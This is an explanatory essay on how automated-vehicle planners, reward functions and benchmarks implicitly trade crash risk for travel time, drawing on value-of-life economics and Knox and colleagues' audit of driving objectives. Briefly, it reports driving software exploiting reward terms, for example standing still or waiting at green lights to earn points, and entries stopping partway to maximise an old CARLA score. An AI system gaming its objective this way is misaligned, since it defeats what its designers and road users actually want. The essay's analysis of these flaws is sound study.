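# How automated vehicles should trade crash risk against travel time

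## How a driving objective trades crash risk for time

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The software chooses how fast to go, how closely to follow the car in front and how much room to leave a cyclist. These choices affect how long the journey takes and how likely it is to end in a crash. Going faster usually saves time but adds risk, so the software in effect trades crash risk for time at some rate. Economists and transport ministries have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly to judge road schemes and safety rules, and their work is one place to look for the right rate.

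A car is approaching a 100-metre row of parked vans on a residential street, and a child could step out between any two of them. The car would pass the row in about 11 seconds at 20 mph, 22 seconds at 10 mph, and 75 seconds at a slow walking pace of 3 mph. Driving slower gives it a better chance of stopping in time and makes the impact softer if it doesn't. But the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich points out in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that a car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid every child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is too slow for people who need to get somewhere. At any speed, the car takes some risk to save some time.

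Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A driverless Waymo taxi had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving away empty at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. A nine-year-old got out of a car in the oncoming queue and hurried from behind a large SUV into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

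According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph by the moment of contact, where the company's model of an attentive human driver gives about 14 mph. That comparison concerns the braking. The federal road safety regulator asked about what came before it: NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution", given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The two matters come apart quite sharply. If the taxi braked evenly from 17 mph to 6, then the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started from just under 16 mph. Driving at 16 instead of 17 costs less than a second per 100 metres. (This is hindsight, of course. Another child, a little closer, would have been hit at 16 mph too, which is why the choice of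 speed has to rest on probabilities.)

### How a planner scores a plan

The planner is the part of the driving software that picks the car's path. At each step it compares candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, usually covering the next few seconds. It predicts what would follow from each candidate, scores it, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The function that produces the score is the *driving objective*, which the software maximises or minimises when it chooses how to drive.

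A driving objective goes by several names. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, call it a reward function, while control engineers minimise a cost, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign. If *G* is the score of one complete drive, the objective ranks ways of driving by the average of *G* over everything that might happen, so a manoeuvre that ends in a crash one time in a thousand incurs a thousandth of the crash penalty.

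Recent planners differ in how they weigh safety against progress. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a learned model predicts how surrounding traffic would respond to each candidate trajectory. The reward combines margin before collision, progress along the route and comfort, and a safety factor reduces the credit for progress and comfort when the model predicts a crash. *Mosaic* (2026) discards unsafe candidates first, then scores the rest on similar terms, with a penalty for those that barely move. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) accounts for areas the car can't see, such as those behind the parked vans. Its cost function includes the predicted risk from hidden areas multiplied by the square of the car's speed, plus a term for falling short of the target position. Raising the weight on hidden risk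 makes the car creep past the vans, while raising the weight on reaching the target speeds it up again.

The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) adds up collision, clearance, progress and comfort with weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1. Collision counts as one if the car overlaps anything, and progress is metres travelled divided by 50. Leaving clearance and comfort aside, a certain collision therefore cancels out 5,000 metres of progress, and a 1% chance of one cancels out 50 metres, or five seconds at 10 metres per second. The weights served an experiment on traffic prediction and may not reflect anyone's view of what a crash is worth in minutes, but they still set a rate of exchange between crash risk and time, and that rate is the same whether the crash scrapes a bumper or kills a pedestrian.

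### Why the rate exists even if nobody wrote it down

Suppose a planner minimises *C* = *A* × *p* + *B* × *t*, where *p* is the chance of a crash and *t* is the journey time in seconds. Saving one second lowers *C* by *B*, so the planner will accept up to *B*/*A* of added crash probability for each second saved, and this ratio is its exchange rate between risk and time. Most real objectives are not weighted sums of *p* and *t*, so their exchange rate changes from one situation to the next. At any given point, it is still the rate at which *C* rises with *t* divided by the rate at which *C* rises with *p*.

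A driving objective that lets a car move must set some exchange rate between crash risk and progress. A moving car nearly always runs a higher risk of harming someone than a parked one, so if the objective ever scores a moving plan above staying parked, progress has outweighed some risk and the penalty on risk must be finite. If the penalty on any risk were unlimited, there would be no exchange rate and the car would stay parked. Engineers run into a version of this in practice. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) observes that human drivers often tolerate a small risk, whereas planners built on a strict no-collision rule may find no acceptable path and stop the vehicle.

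Rules such as passing parked vans at 15 mph at most, or rejecting any plan above some level of risk, matter, but they still trade crash risk for time. Whoever sets the limit at 15 mph has judged that the time saved by going from 14 to 15 is worth the added risk and that the time saved by going from 15 to 16 is not. Those two judgements put a lower and an upper bound on the rate at which risk is traded for time, but only for someone who knows how risky each speed is, and often nobody does. A ceiling on risk doesn't settle how to make that trade below the ceiling. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a very heavy fixed penalty once the probability of collision passes 5%, but below 5% the trade depends on an adjustable weight on that probability.

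The problem also affects driving software that doesn't learn from rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that conflicting aims are hard to combine in one function, and says the same of the objectives inside conventional, modular driving systems. A system that learns by copying human drivers adopts whatever rate they used to trade crash risk for time.

The weights in the objective set how much *predicted* crash risk the car accepts per second saved. If the predictions understate the chance of a crash tenfold, the car accepts ten times as much real risk per second saved as the weights imply. An engineer who reads only the weights will miss this error.

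### Putting a price on each side

Knox and colleagues propose writing the objective in a currency, so that each part has a unit that people outside the engineering team can check. This requires putting a price on both risk and time.

The price for risk is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some cause this year, and each would pay $140 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $14 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page gives the same example with $100 per person, for a VSL of $10 million. The higher figure is closer to current US practice, since the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation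 of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now yields $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is, as the economist Alan Krupnick explains in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit". The name misleads people so much that the EPA has proposed replacing it. Someone who pays $140 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $14 million, and the EPA says the VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. The VSL also differs from court compensation, which a judge or jury awards after a death to particular people for their losses. The VSL applies beforehand, when nobody knows who will die or whether anyone will.

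Economists estimate this value in two ways. A *revealed preference* is a valuation they infer from what people do. In an example from the economist Kip Viscusi, reported by Marketplace (2019), workers earn about $1,000 a year more for jobs that carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options offer similar evidence. A *stated preference* is a valuation inferred from what people say they would choose in a survey, as in the $140 question above. The method matters because the answers can differ. The EPA's long-standing figure drew on 26 studies, 21 of wages and only five of survey answers.

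The price for time is the *value of travel time* (VTT), the money a traveller would pay to shorten a journey by one hour. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) explains that saving time is valuable because the traveller could spend it on paid work or leisure, and because the journey itself may be tiring or unpleasant. Researchers can estimate VTT by asking travellers or by observing their choices, such as whether they pay for a toll road when a free road runs alongside it. A comparison table from Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value for local personal trips as $21.80 an hour.

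Dividing the VSL by the VTT gives *hours per life*, the hours of travel time treated as equal in worth to one statistical life. With round numbers:

$14 million ÷ $20 an hour = 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

There are 42 million minutes in 700,000 hours, so saving one traveller one minute justifies at most about a 1 in 42 million added chance of a death. Slowing from 20 mph to 10 for the parked vans delays a lone passenger by about 11 seconds, worth six cents. At these values, the car should slow down if doing so reduces the chance of killing someone by more than about 1 in 225 million.

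The calculation assumes that a minute is worth a sixtieth of an hour, which suits road schemes better than it suits a vehicle's planner. The Department of Transportation acknowledges research suggesting that very small time savings may be worth almost nothing. It still values every minute equally, because it found no persuasive evidence of where a threshold would lie and because any large saving consists of many small ones. A planner's decisions each save or lose only seconds, so valuing them this way depends heavily on the argument that small savings add up. A passenger may not notice an eleven-second delay at one row of vans, but would notice the total delay if the vehicle were as cautious on every street of the journey.

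The limit is "at most" 1 in 42 million because crashes also cause injuries and property damage, which governments price in the same way as deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation's guidance for grant applicants (2024) sorts injuries on a six-point scale, from minor to not survivable, sets values for reducing them, and counts property damage. A full objective would multiply the chance of each outcome by its price, sum the results, and add the cost of the time. On slow streets, injuries could make up much of the total, and every dollar of expected injury cost reduces the added risk of death that the time saved can justify.

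A harder problem is who bears the risk. *External risk* is crash risk that a vehicle imposes on people outside it. When a driver buys a safer car or pays a toll, the money, the time and most of the risk are the driver's own. In Santa Monica the taxi was empty, so nobody inside could be hurt and no passenger was saving time, while the child bore the danger. Standard benefit-cost analysis would still add up all the gains and losses. The EPA explains that if total gains exceed total losses, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. It also acknowledges that the test does not depend on who wins and who loses, and nobody in fact pays a pedestrian for the added risk of a faster car. Some planners do count that risk, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) plans around collective risk instead of the car's own, but counting external risk does not settle whether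 saving a passenger a minute justifies imposing any of it.

It is unclear what the exchange rate between crash risk and travel time should be. The figure of 700,000 hours comes from two round American numbers, and either could be wrong for another country, or for a passenger who can sleep on the way to work. It is also unclear who should set the rate. Human drivers make these choices by intuition, one street at a time, but Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that automated vehicles must encode them systematically across all vehicles. Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy", and at present engineers write the algorithms. A further open question is whether the car should follow the rate implied by people's behaviour or the one implied by their survey answers, if the two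 differ.

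## What published driving objectives imply about acceptable risk

A published driving objective comes with numbers that readers can use to work out how many crashes it allows. Knox and colleagues did this for objectives from reinforcement learning research, in a study posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 papers and chose 10 for close study. Nine of the ten left out part of the problem the software had to solve, such as how long a time step lasts or what ends a drive, so Knox and colleagues asked the papers' authors for the missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten simulations, which left nine objectives to test.

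### A certain crash or a parked car

The first test compares two outcomes. In one, the car drives faultlessly to the halfway point of its trip and then crashes. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine objectives gave the crash the higher score.

In 2019, Jianyu Chen and colleagues published an objective for driving round a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car gains up to 5 points for speed and loses 0.1 points for time. It loses 10 points if it hits something, about as many as it can gain in a fifth of a second of driving. Knox and colleagues calculate that on a 125-metre route, a complete trip scores 1,225 and a crash halfway scores 601.5. A car that stays parked until the 50-second limit scores −50.

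Crashing still costs the car something under this objective, because the drive ends and the second half of the points is lost. Software trained on it would learn to avoid crashes that it can avoid. But a car that always crashed halfway would still score better than one that never set out. (One of the seven objectives came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should hold it to the standards of a real road.)

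### The indifference point

The other two objectives pass this test, but a real car that sets off faces only some chance of a crash. What matters is how high that chance must be before parking scores better. Let *p* be the share of drives that arrive safely, and suppose that the rest crash halfway. Driving and parking score the same when

G(parked) = *p* × G(arrival) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash).

Solving for the number of safe arrivals per crash gives

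*p* / (1 − *p*) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(parked)].

The top of the fraction is what a crash loses compared with parking, and the bottom is what an arrival gains. A drive that crashes also covers half the route first, so

kilometres per crash = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length in kilometres.

The resulting crash rate is the objective's *indifference point*, at which driving and staying parked score equally. If the car crashes more often than that, parking scores higher.

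For a 10 km trip on which arriving scores +1, parking scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −9, *p* is 0.9, or nine safe arrivals for each crash. Nine full trips and one half trip make 95 km per crash. A commuter who drove 20 km a day at that rate would crash about once a week, and the objective would still score driving as no worse than parking.

If the software earns +1 for each 10 km trip, requiring a million kilometres per crash means setting the crash penalty at about 100,000, because a million kilometres is 100,000 trips. Shorter trips require a larger penalty. If the software earns its +1 for crossing a single 40-metre junction, as it does in a good deal of research, the same standard requires a penalty of about 25 million.

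The stricter of the two objectives that passed the first test came from Cai and colleagues (2019), whose software steers a car through a crowd. It subtracts 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) points for a collision at *v* metres per second. Over a 40-metre trip at walking pace, a safe arrival scores −31, parking until the 120-second limit scores −120, and a halfway crash scores about −2,342. (The appendix by Knox and colleagues gives −516 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but their final answer includes it.) Driving and parking therefore score equally on average when the car crashes once per 25 safe arrivals, or once every 1.02 km. For the other objective, which covers turns at junctions with a poor view, the equivalent figure is one crash every 0.11 km.

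Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. They chose two groups as rough bounds on what society tolerates: 16- and 17-year-olds, who can legally drive, and the same age group when drunk. Even under the strictest of the nine objectives, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would be acceptable.

The comparison is crude because simulators count every contact, while police reports miss many small bumps. The parked score also depends on a time limit that researchers often set for convenience. Halving Cai and colleagues' limit to 60 seconds would raise their figure from about 1 km per crash to about 3. If parking carried no penalty, their car would never leave, since even a perfect trip scores below zero. But no plausible correction of this sort would close a gap of 2,000. A more serious limitation is that all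 nine objectives come from research. The audit did not examine the weights in vehicles that carry the public, which could be far stricter.

### Why researchers keep the penalty small

Low collision penalties have a practical defence. Software that learns by trial and error drives terribly at first. If the penalty for crashing is high enough, the software will learn to stay parked, which is the right choice given how badly it drives, but it then gets no practice at driving.

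Knox and colleagues answer that this confuses the true objective with the rewards used in training. A collision penalty low enough to keep a learner moving depends on the learner's current skill, so it would have to rise as the learner improved, but the harm done by a crash doesn't depend on the driver's skill. They would set the true objective at the level of risk that people want on real roads and keep it fixed. Temporary training rewards could offset most of the collision penalty at first and shrink to zero as the driving improved. Another remedy is to start training with software that already drives tolerably well.

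Researchers mostly set driving objectives by trial and error. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at theirs, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. This method finds weights that work with one learning algorithm in one simulator, and it doesn't require anyone to work out how many crashes those weights allow.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, are unusually open about why their collision penalty is small. Their software earns one point for each per cent of the route it completes, up to 100. A collision ends the drive and also takes away one point, a penalty they say must be small enough not to punish the learner for starting to drive. The method works well for training, and it beat earlier reinforcement-learning planners by wide margins in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

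The objective still fails the parked-car test. Parking scores 0, while a crash halfway along the route scores 49. On the benchmark's routes of 1 to 2 km, a certain crash outscores parking once the car has gone 10 or 20 metres. Most of the penalty for crashing comes from losing the rest of the route, so it shrinks as the car nears its destination. A crash loses 51 points at the halfway mark but only three with 2% of the route left, even though the pedestrian would be hurt just as badly in either place.

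A heavy collision penalty is one reason a car may learn not to move, but it isn't the only one. Jaeger and colleagues trained driving software on an older objective with many separate terms. With larger batches of experience, the software got stuck not driving on many routes, because standing still scored well for position and direction. With smaller batches, training sometimes produced a car that waited at green lights, because it could earn points for stopping correctly at the next red.

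### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

The audit covered papers published up to about 2020, and some later objectives address concerns it raised. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) takes up one of these, a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the objective penalizes delay, the penalties can add up until waiting scores worse than hitting the obstacle. The paper therefore drops the penalty for running out of time and adds one for getting into danger, whether or not a crash follows.

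The penalty works like a field around each vehicle or obstacle. When the automated car follows another, the size of the field is set by the safe gap, which is the distance needed to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the automated car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. The penalty is greatest where the vehicles would touch and falls almost to zero beyond the safe gap. The learner is therefore penalized for tailgating even on drives without a crash.

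The field greatly reduced collisions at simulated junctions without traffic lights. When the objective added only progress and traffic rules to the rewards for how a drive ends, 42.5% of drives in the lightest traffic had a collision, compared with 19.6% under the full objective. In the heaviest traffic, the rates were 61.9% and 38.8%.

The same results give another way to run the parked-car test. A parked car can't score above zero under this objective, since it makes no progress and loses points for falling short of the desired speed. In medium traffic the fully trained car collided on 30.5% of its drives and left the road on another 8.9%, yet its average score was 0.32. So although the risk field made the car drive more safely, a car that failed on nearly two drives in five still scored higher than a parked one would. In the heaviest traffic the average score was −0.10.

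Other recent objectives have arrival rewards and collision penalties much like those in the audit. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) awards 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision, the same values as a 2020 objective that Knox and colleagues examined. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 for arrival and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) awards 1 for reaching a goal and, for a collision, deducts between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second.

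| Objective | Arrival | Collision | Trips per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* | +100 | −50 | 1.0 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pedestrian | +25 | −15 | 1.1 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, at top speed | +50 | −50 | 1.5 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, strictest setting, 10 m/s | +1 | −4 | 4.5 |

The table scores parking as zero and counts a crashed drive as half a trip. It leaves out the points a car gains or loses along the way, which can change the result in either direction, and any limit on risk that a method may set outside its reward. It is a rough guide to the size of the penalties, which are small, though heavier ones exist. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests about −3,000 for a collision, but how strict that is depends on the reward the car receives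 for each safe moment.

Some of this work varies the weights deliberately. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) train many simulated cars together and give each a random collision penalty, so that the traffic includes both reckless and careful drivers. At 10 metres per second, even the most careful car loses only 2 points for hitting another vehicle, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. Reckless settings are useful for simulated opponents, but safety depends on the setting the engineers choose when the finished software drives.

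*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an objective that directly penalises travel time. At the end of training, the penalty is 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second and, if the time step is measured in seconds, 0.000025 points for each second of driving. Such a collision therefore counts as much as 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, of driving. The true figure is lower because the objective also rewards speed along the lane and reaching the goal.

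### How benchmarks score a crash

The rules that benchmarks use to rank driving software are also driving objectives. They can also influence the rewards used to train that software. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, designed their reward so that the best possible driving under it would also get the best score on the CARLA benchmark.

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is the percentage completed, divided by one plus a sum of penalties. Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the sum, hitting a vehicle 0.7 and hitting a fixed object 0.6. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 100 ÷ 2 = 50, and one that hits ten scores 100 ÷ 11, or about 9. A parked car scores 0. Since the score can't fall below zero, no crash rate makes parking the better choice, so the rule has no indifference point between driving and parking.

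It also penalises a car that fails to keep up with nearby traffic, by up to 0.4 at the end of each quarter of the route, or 1.6 in all. With the maximum penalty, a car that finishes without hitting anything scores 100 ÷ 2.6, or about 38, which is less than the 50 for a car that keeps up with traffic but hits a pedestrian.

The previous version of the rule did sometimes favour stopping. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision multiplied the score, by 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.6 for a vehicle. Suppose that a car hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route. Its running score under the two rules would be:

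| Route completed | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under the old rule, this car scored highest by stopping halfway. Competitors noticed and began looking for the best point to stop. The CARLA team considered this contrary to the spirit of the contest and changed the formula in March 2025. Under the new formula, a car that crashes at a steady rate always raises its score by continuing, however high the rate. The change is sensible for a contest meant to improve driving software, because a program that stops early reveals little about how well it drives. But the new formula would be alarming as a driving objective, because a car that hits something every few hundred metres ought to stop.

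NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, is stricter in one respect. It scores a few seconds of driving at a time, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its original formula as

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC indicates whether the car avoided an imminent collision, EP measures its progress, and C measures comfort. According to Dauner (2024), NC drops to 0.5 if the car hits something like a traffic cone, and to 0 if it is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, which reduces the whole score to 0.

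A car that starts at rest on a clear road and stays there makes no progress but gets full marks for everything else, so it scores (5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. Parking therefore scores higher than a certain crash, and NAVSIM passes the test that seven of Knox and colleagues' nine objectives failed. But a perfect drive scores 1, so driving has the same average score as parking when 58% of drives are perfect and 42% end in a collision. The second version of the benchmark adds more marks that a parked car can earn. By the formula in *Vault* (2026), parking scores 11/16, or 0.69, and the tolerable share of collisions falls to 31%.

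Under the same formula, if a car that is already moving covers 10% less ground, a perfect score falls by about 0.042. Slowing down that much therefore raises the expected score only if it cuts the chance of a crash in those few seconds by more than about 4 percentage points, unless it also improves the mark for imminent collisions. On a real street, a 4% chance of hitting someone every few seconds would be catastrophic. A benchmark can still rank programs usefully without weighing crash risk against progress correctly, because good programs rarely crash in its scenes and their scores differ for other reasons, but the error becomes a problem when someone trains a car to maximise the score.

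### Pricing the whole drive in money

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers choose weights badly partly because the things being weighed have different units. Nobody has strong intuitions about how many points of comfort a collision is worth. They propose an objective measured in currency, which would score each drive by the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over everyone it affects: passengers, the operator, other road users and people living nearby. Outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation then put at $11.6 million.

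A rough calculation shows how much stricter this would be. Suppose a 10 km ride is worth $10 more to the passenger than it costs to provide, and the only harm counted is death, at the $14 million used earlier. The ride breaks even at one death per 1.4 million trips, or 14 million kilometres. Including injuries and damage would make the standard stricter still. The penalty comes from an explicit value that people can dispute, so no one has to tune it until the car drives acceptably.

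Other parts of a drive are harder to price. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover the same share of the distance on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, so a designer can't value progress at a fixed number of cents per kilometre. Breaking the law brings fines, lost time and perhaps prison, and some of the cost falls on courts and police. A designer also has to avoid counting the same cost twice, for example by listing repairs separately when the price of a collision already includes them. Software can instead learn an objective from people's behaviour or choices, but Knox and colleagues would put the result through the same tests.

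*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) comes close to the proposal. The paper, whose first author works at Volvo, describes software trained to drive a simulated 44-tonne truck along 3 km of motorway. Each hour costs €50 in driver's pay, and each kilowatt-hour of electricity costs €0.50. Completing the trip earns €4.41, the lowest possible running cost of €3.68 plus a 20% profit.

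The objective prices a collision at €1,000, the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner has to pay. This leaves out what the insurer pays and puts no value on the life or health of people in the other vehicle, so it omits almost all the external risk. The €1,000 equals 20 hours of the driver's pay.

With these prices, a successful trip makes a profit of €0.73 and a crash halfway loses about €1,002. If leaving the truck in the depot scores zero, driving breaks even at about 1,370 safe trips per crash, or 4,100 km. If the truck is parked on the road until the simulation times out, with the driver still being paid, parking costs €2.78 and the break-even distance drops to about 855 km per crash. Both thresholds are hundreds of times stricter than any objective in the original audit, but they are not strict for a 44-tonne truck, since the drunk teenagers in that audit drove roughly 2,000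 km per crash.

For an objective to keep a vehicle in the depot unless it could drive at least a million kilometres per crash, it would have to price a collision at about €243,000. Including harm to victims could bring the price to roughly that level. If one collision in a hundred killed someone, a value of statistical life of $14 million would add $140,000 to the average cost of a collision, before counting injuries.

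The study also lets users weight the prices. Its software learns one policy that takes weights for safety, driver cost and energy cost as inputs, so an operator can change the truck's driving style without retraining the policy. But this brings back the problem that money was supposed to solve, because an operator can make a collision count for less without having to defend a lower price for it. If the operator gives driver cost three times the weight of safety, a collision is worth less than seven hours of the driver's time instead of 20.

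The price probably had less influence on safety in the experiments than these figures suggest. A separate filter blocked any lane change without enough room, and Pathare and colleagues kept only policies that had no collisions in testing. But they tested each policy on only five trips, totalling about 15 km. A truck that crashed once every 855 km on average would complete 15 km without a crash 98% of the time.

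They also calculate the best constant speed for an empty road, 24.04 metres per second, or about 87 km/h. This speed minimises the combined cost of wages, which fall as the truck drives faster, and electricity, which rises. Under this formula, a truck with no driver to pay would go as slowly as the time limit allowed. The calculation omits the chance of a crash at each speed, so raising the price of a collision from €1,000 to €1 million would not change the result.

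## From a price to a speed and a following distance

Pathare and colleagues calculated the best speed for their truck without counting the danger of going faster. Including that danger requires a value of a statistical life and an estimate of how steeply deaths rise with speed.

Consider one car on an open road at a steady speed *v*. A kilometre takes 1/*v* hours, so

time cost per km = VTT ÷ *v*.

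Suppose that cars kill *f*₀ people per kilometre at a reference speed *v*₀, and that the death rate grows with some power *k* of speed. Then

death cost per km = VSL × *f*₀ × (*v* ÷ *v*₀)^*k*.

Driving faster lowers the cost of travel time but raises the cost of deaths, and the best speed minimizes the sum of the two. That speed depends heavily on *k*. Driving 10% faster raises the death rate by 21% if *k* is 2 and by 46% if *k* is 4.

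### How steeply deaths rise with speed

Traffic researchers call this relation the power model. Its standard version comes from Nilsson's *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004), a thesis from Lund University in Sweden. Nilsson took the exponents from physics: 2 for accidents that injure anyone, 3 for those that kill or seriously injure, and 4 for fatal ones. Deaths rise a little faster than fatal accidents, because a faster crash can also kill more of the people in it.

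Other researchers have since estimated the exponents from places where a new speed limit or speed cameras changed how fast people drove. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) lists dozens of such cases. When Norway cut the limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 km of road, mean speed fell from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h and deaths fell by about 29%, which implies a *k* of about 6. When Hungary raised a limit from 80 to 90 km/h, mean speed rose by only 2 km/h and deaths rose by 13%, which implies a *k* of about 4.7. Single cases like these are noisy, so more reliable exponents come from pooling many of them.

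Elvik's earlier *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2009) pooled 526 estimates from 115 studies. It put the exponent for deaths at 4.6 on rural roads and freeways and 3.0 on urban and residential roads. The 95% confidence interval for the urban exponent runs from −0.5 to 6.5, so those data alone could not rule out that speed has no effect on deaths in towns.

The power model also predicts the same percentage fall in fatal accidents when traffic slows from 100 to 75 km/h as when it slows from 20 to 15, which is odd because few accidents at 20 km/h kill anyone. In *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model*, Elvik (2013) therefore tried an exponential curve, in which each extra km/h multiplies fatal accidents by the same factor, about 1.07. Both curves fitted the data almost perfectly, which Elvik thought was partly because the data had been averaged into bands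 of 10 km/h. The curves differ most at high speeds. At 115 km/h, one more km/h adds nearly twice as many fatal accidents on the exponential curve as on the power curve.

The 2019 meta-analysis used only studies with data from after 2000, and it found a steeper relation than before. Its best estimates of *k* are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents, compared with an older figure of about 2 for injury accidents. In the exponential version, deaths rise by about 8% per km/h. Elvik and colleagues suggest that modern braking and stability systems may explain the change, because a car with them might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas a car without them might crash at either speed. The evidence is thin, since they had only 18 estimates for deaths, and a simpler weighted average gives 4.4. A *k* of 4 is slightly below most of these figures for deaths and is a convenient round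 number.

Most of this evidence concerns the average speed of all the traffic on a road, while a planner chooses the speed of one car. To see whether this matters, Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars in crashes with those of other cars at the same places. The curve for individual drivers had the same shape and was perhaps slightly flatter. But the Australian studies did not control for who was driving, as the traffic researcher Ezra Hauer had objected. People who speed may also take other risks, so the curve may partly reflect differences between drivers, which don't arise when the same software drives at every speed.

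### Pedestrians

For pedestrians, researchers mostly measure only the chance that a person dies once a car has hit them. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies covering about 36,000 pedestrians. Each extra km/h of impact speed raised the odds of death by 11%. The chance of death was 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 50% at 59 and 90% at 80.

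These figures may be somewhat too high at low speeds, because many of the pooled studies used databases that overrepresented severe crashes and only some corrected for it. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) made this correction for a sample of 202 recent crashes, none involving children under 16. The chance of death reached 10% only at 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h, though the odds rose a little faster, by 13% per km/h. The study also found that raising the bonnet by 33 cm, from the height of a typical car's to that of a typical pickup's, increased the chance of serious or fatal injury from 29% to 60%, so the same software ought to drive more slowly in a pickup.

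Neither curve gives *k* directly, because both leave out the chance of hitting anyone and both use the speed at impact, which depends on how much the car braked first. Suppose someone steps out 20 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, the car hits the person at about 11 km/h, with well under a 1% chance of killing them on Hussain and colleagues' curve. From 60 km/h, it hits them at about 38 km/h, with a chance of just over 10%. At that distance, driving 20% faster multiplies the risk of death about fifteenfold.

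People step out at all distances, of course, and for many of them the extra speed makes less difference. If the distance is random, the same assumptions make deaths rise with roughly the fifth power of speed at around 50 km/h. That is higher than the 3.0 measured on urban roads but inside its wide interval. (The measured figure also covers everyone who dies on those roads, including people in cars.)

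### The speed with the lowest cost

The total cost per kilometre is lowest where a small increase in speed saves exactly as much in time as it adds in deaths. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

VTT ÷ *v*² = *k* × VSL × *f*₀ × *v*^(*k*−1) ÷ *v*₀^*k*.

Multiplying both sides by *v* turns the left side into the time cost per kilometre and the right side into *k* times the death cost. At the best speed, then,

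death cost = time cost ÷ *k*,

and solving for the speed gives

*v** = *v*₀ × [VTT ÷ (*k* × VSL × *f*₀ × *v*₀)]^(1/(*k*+1)).

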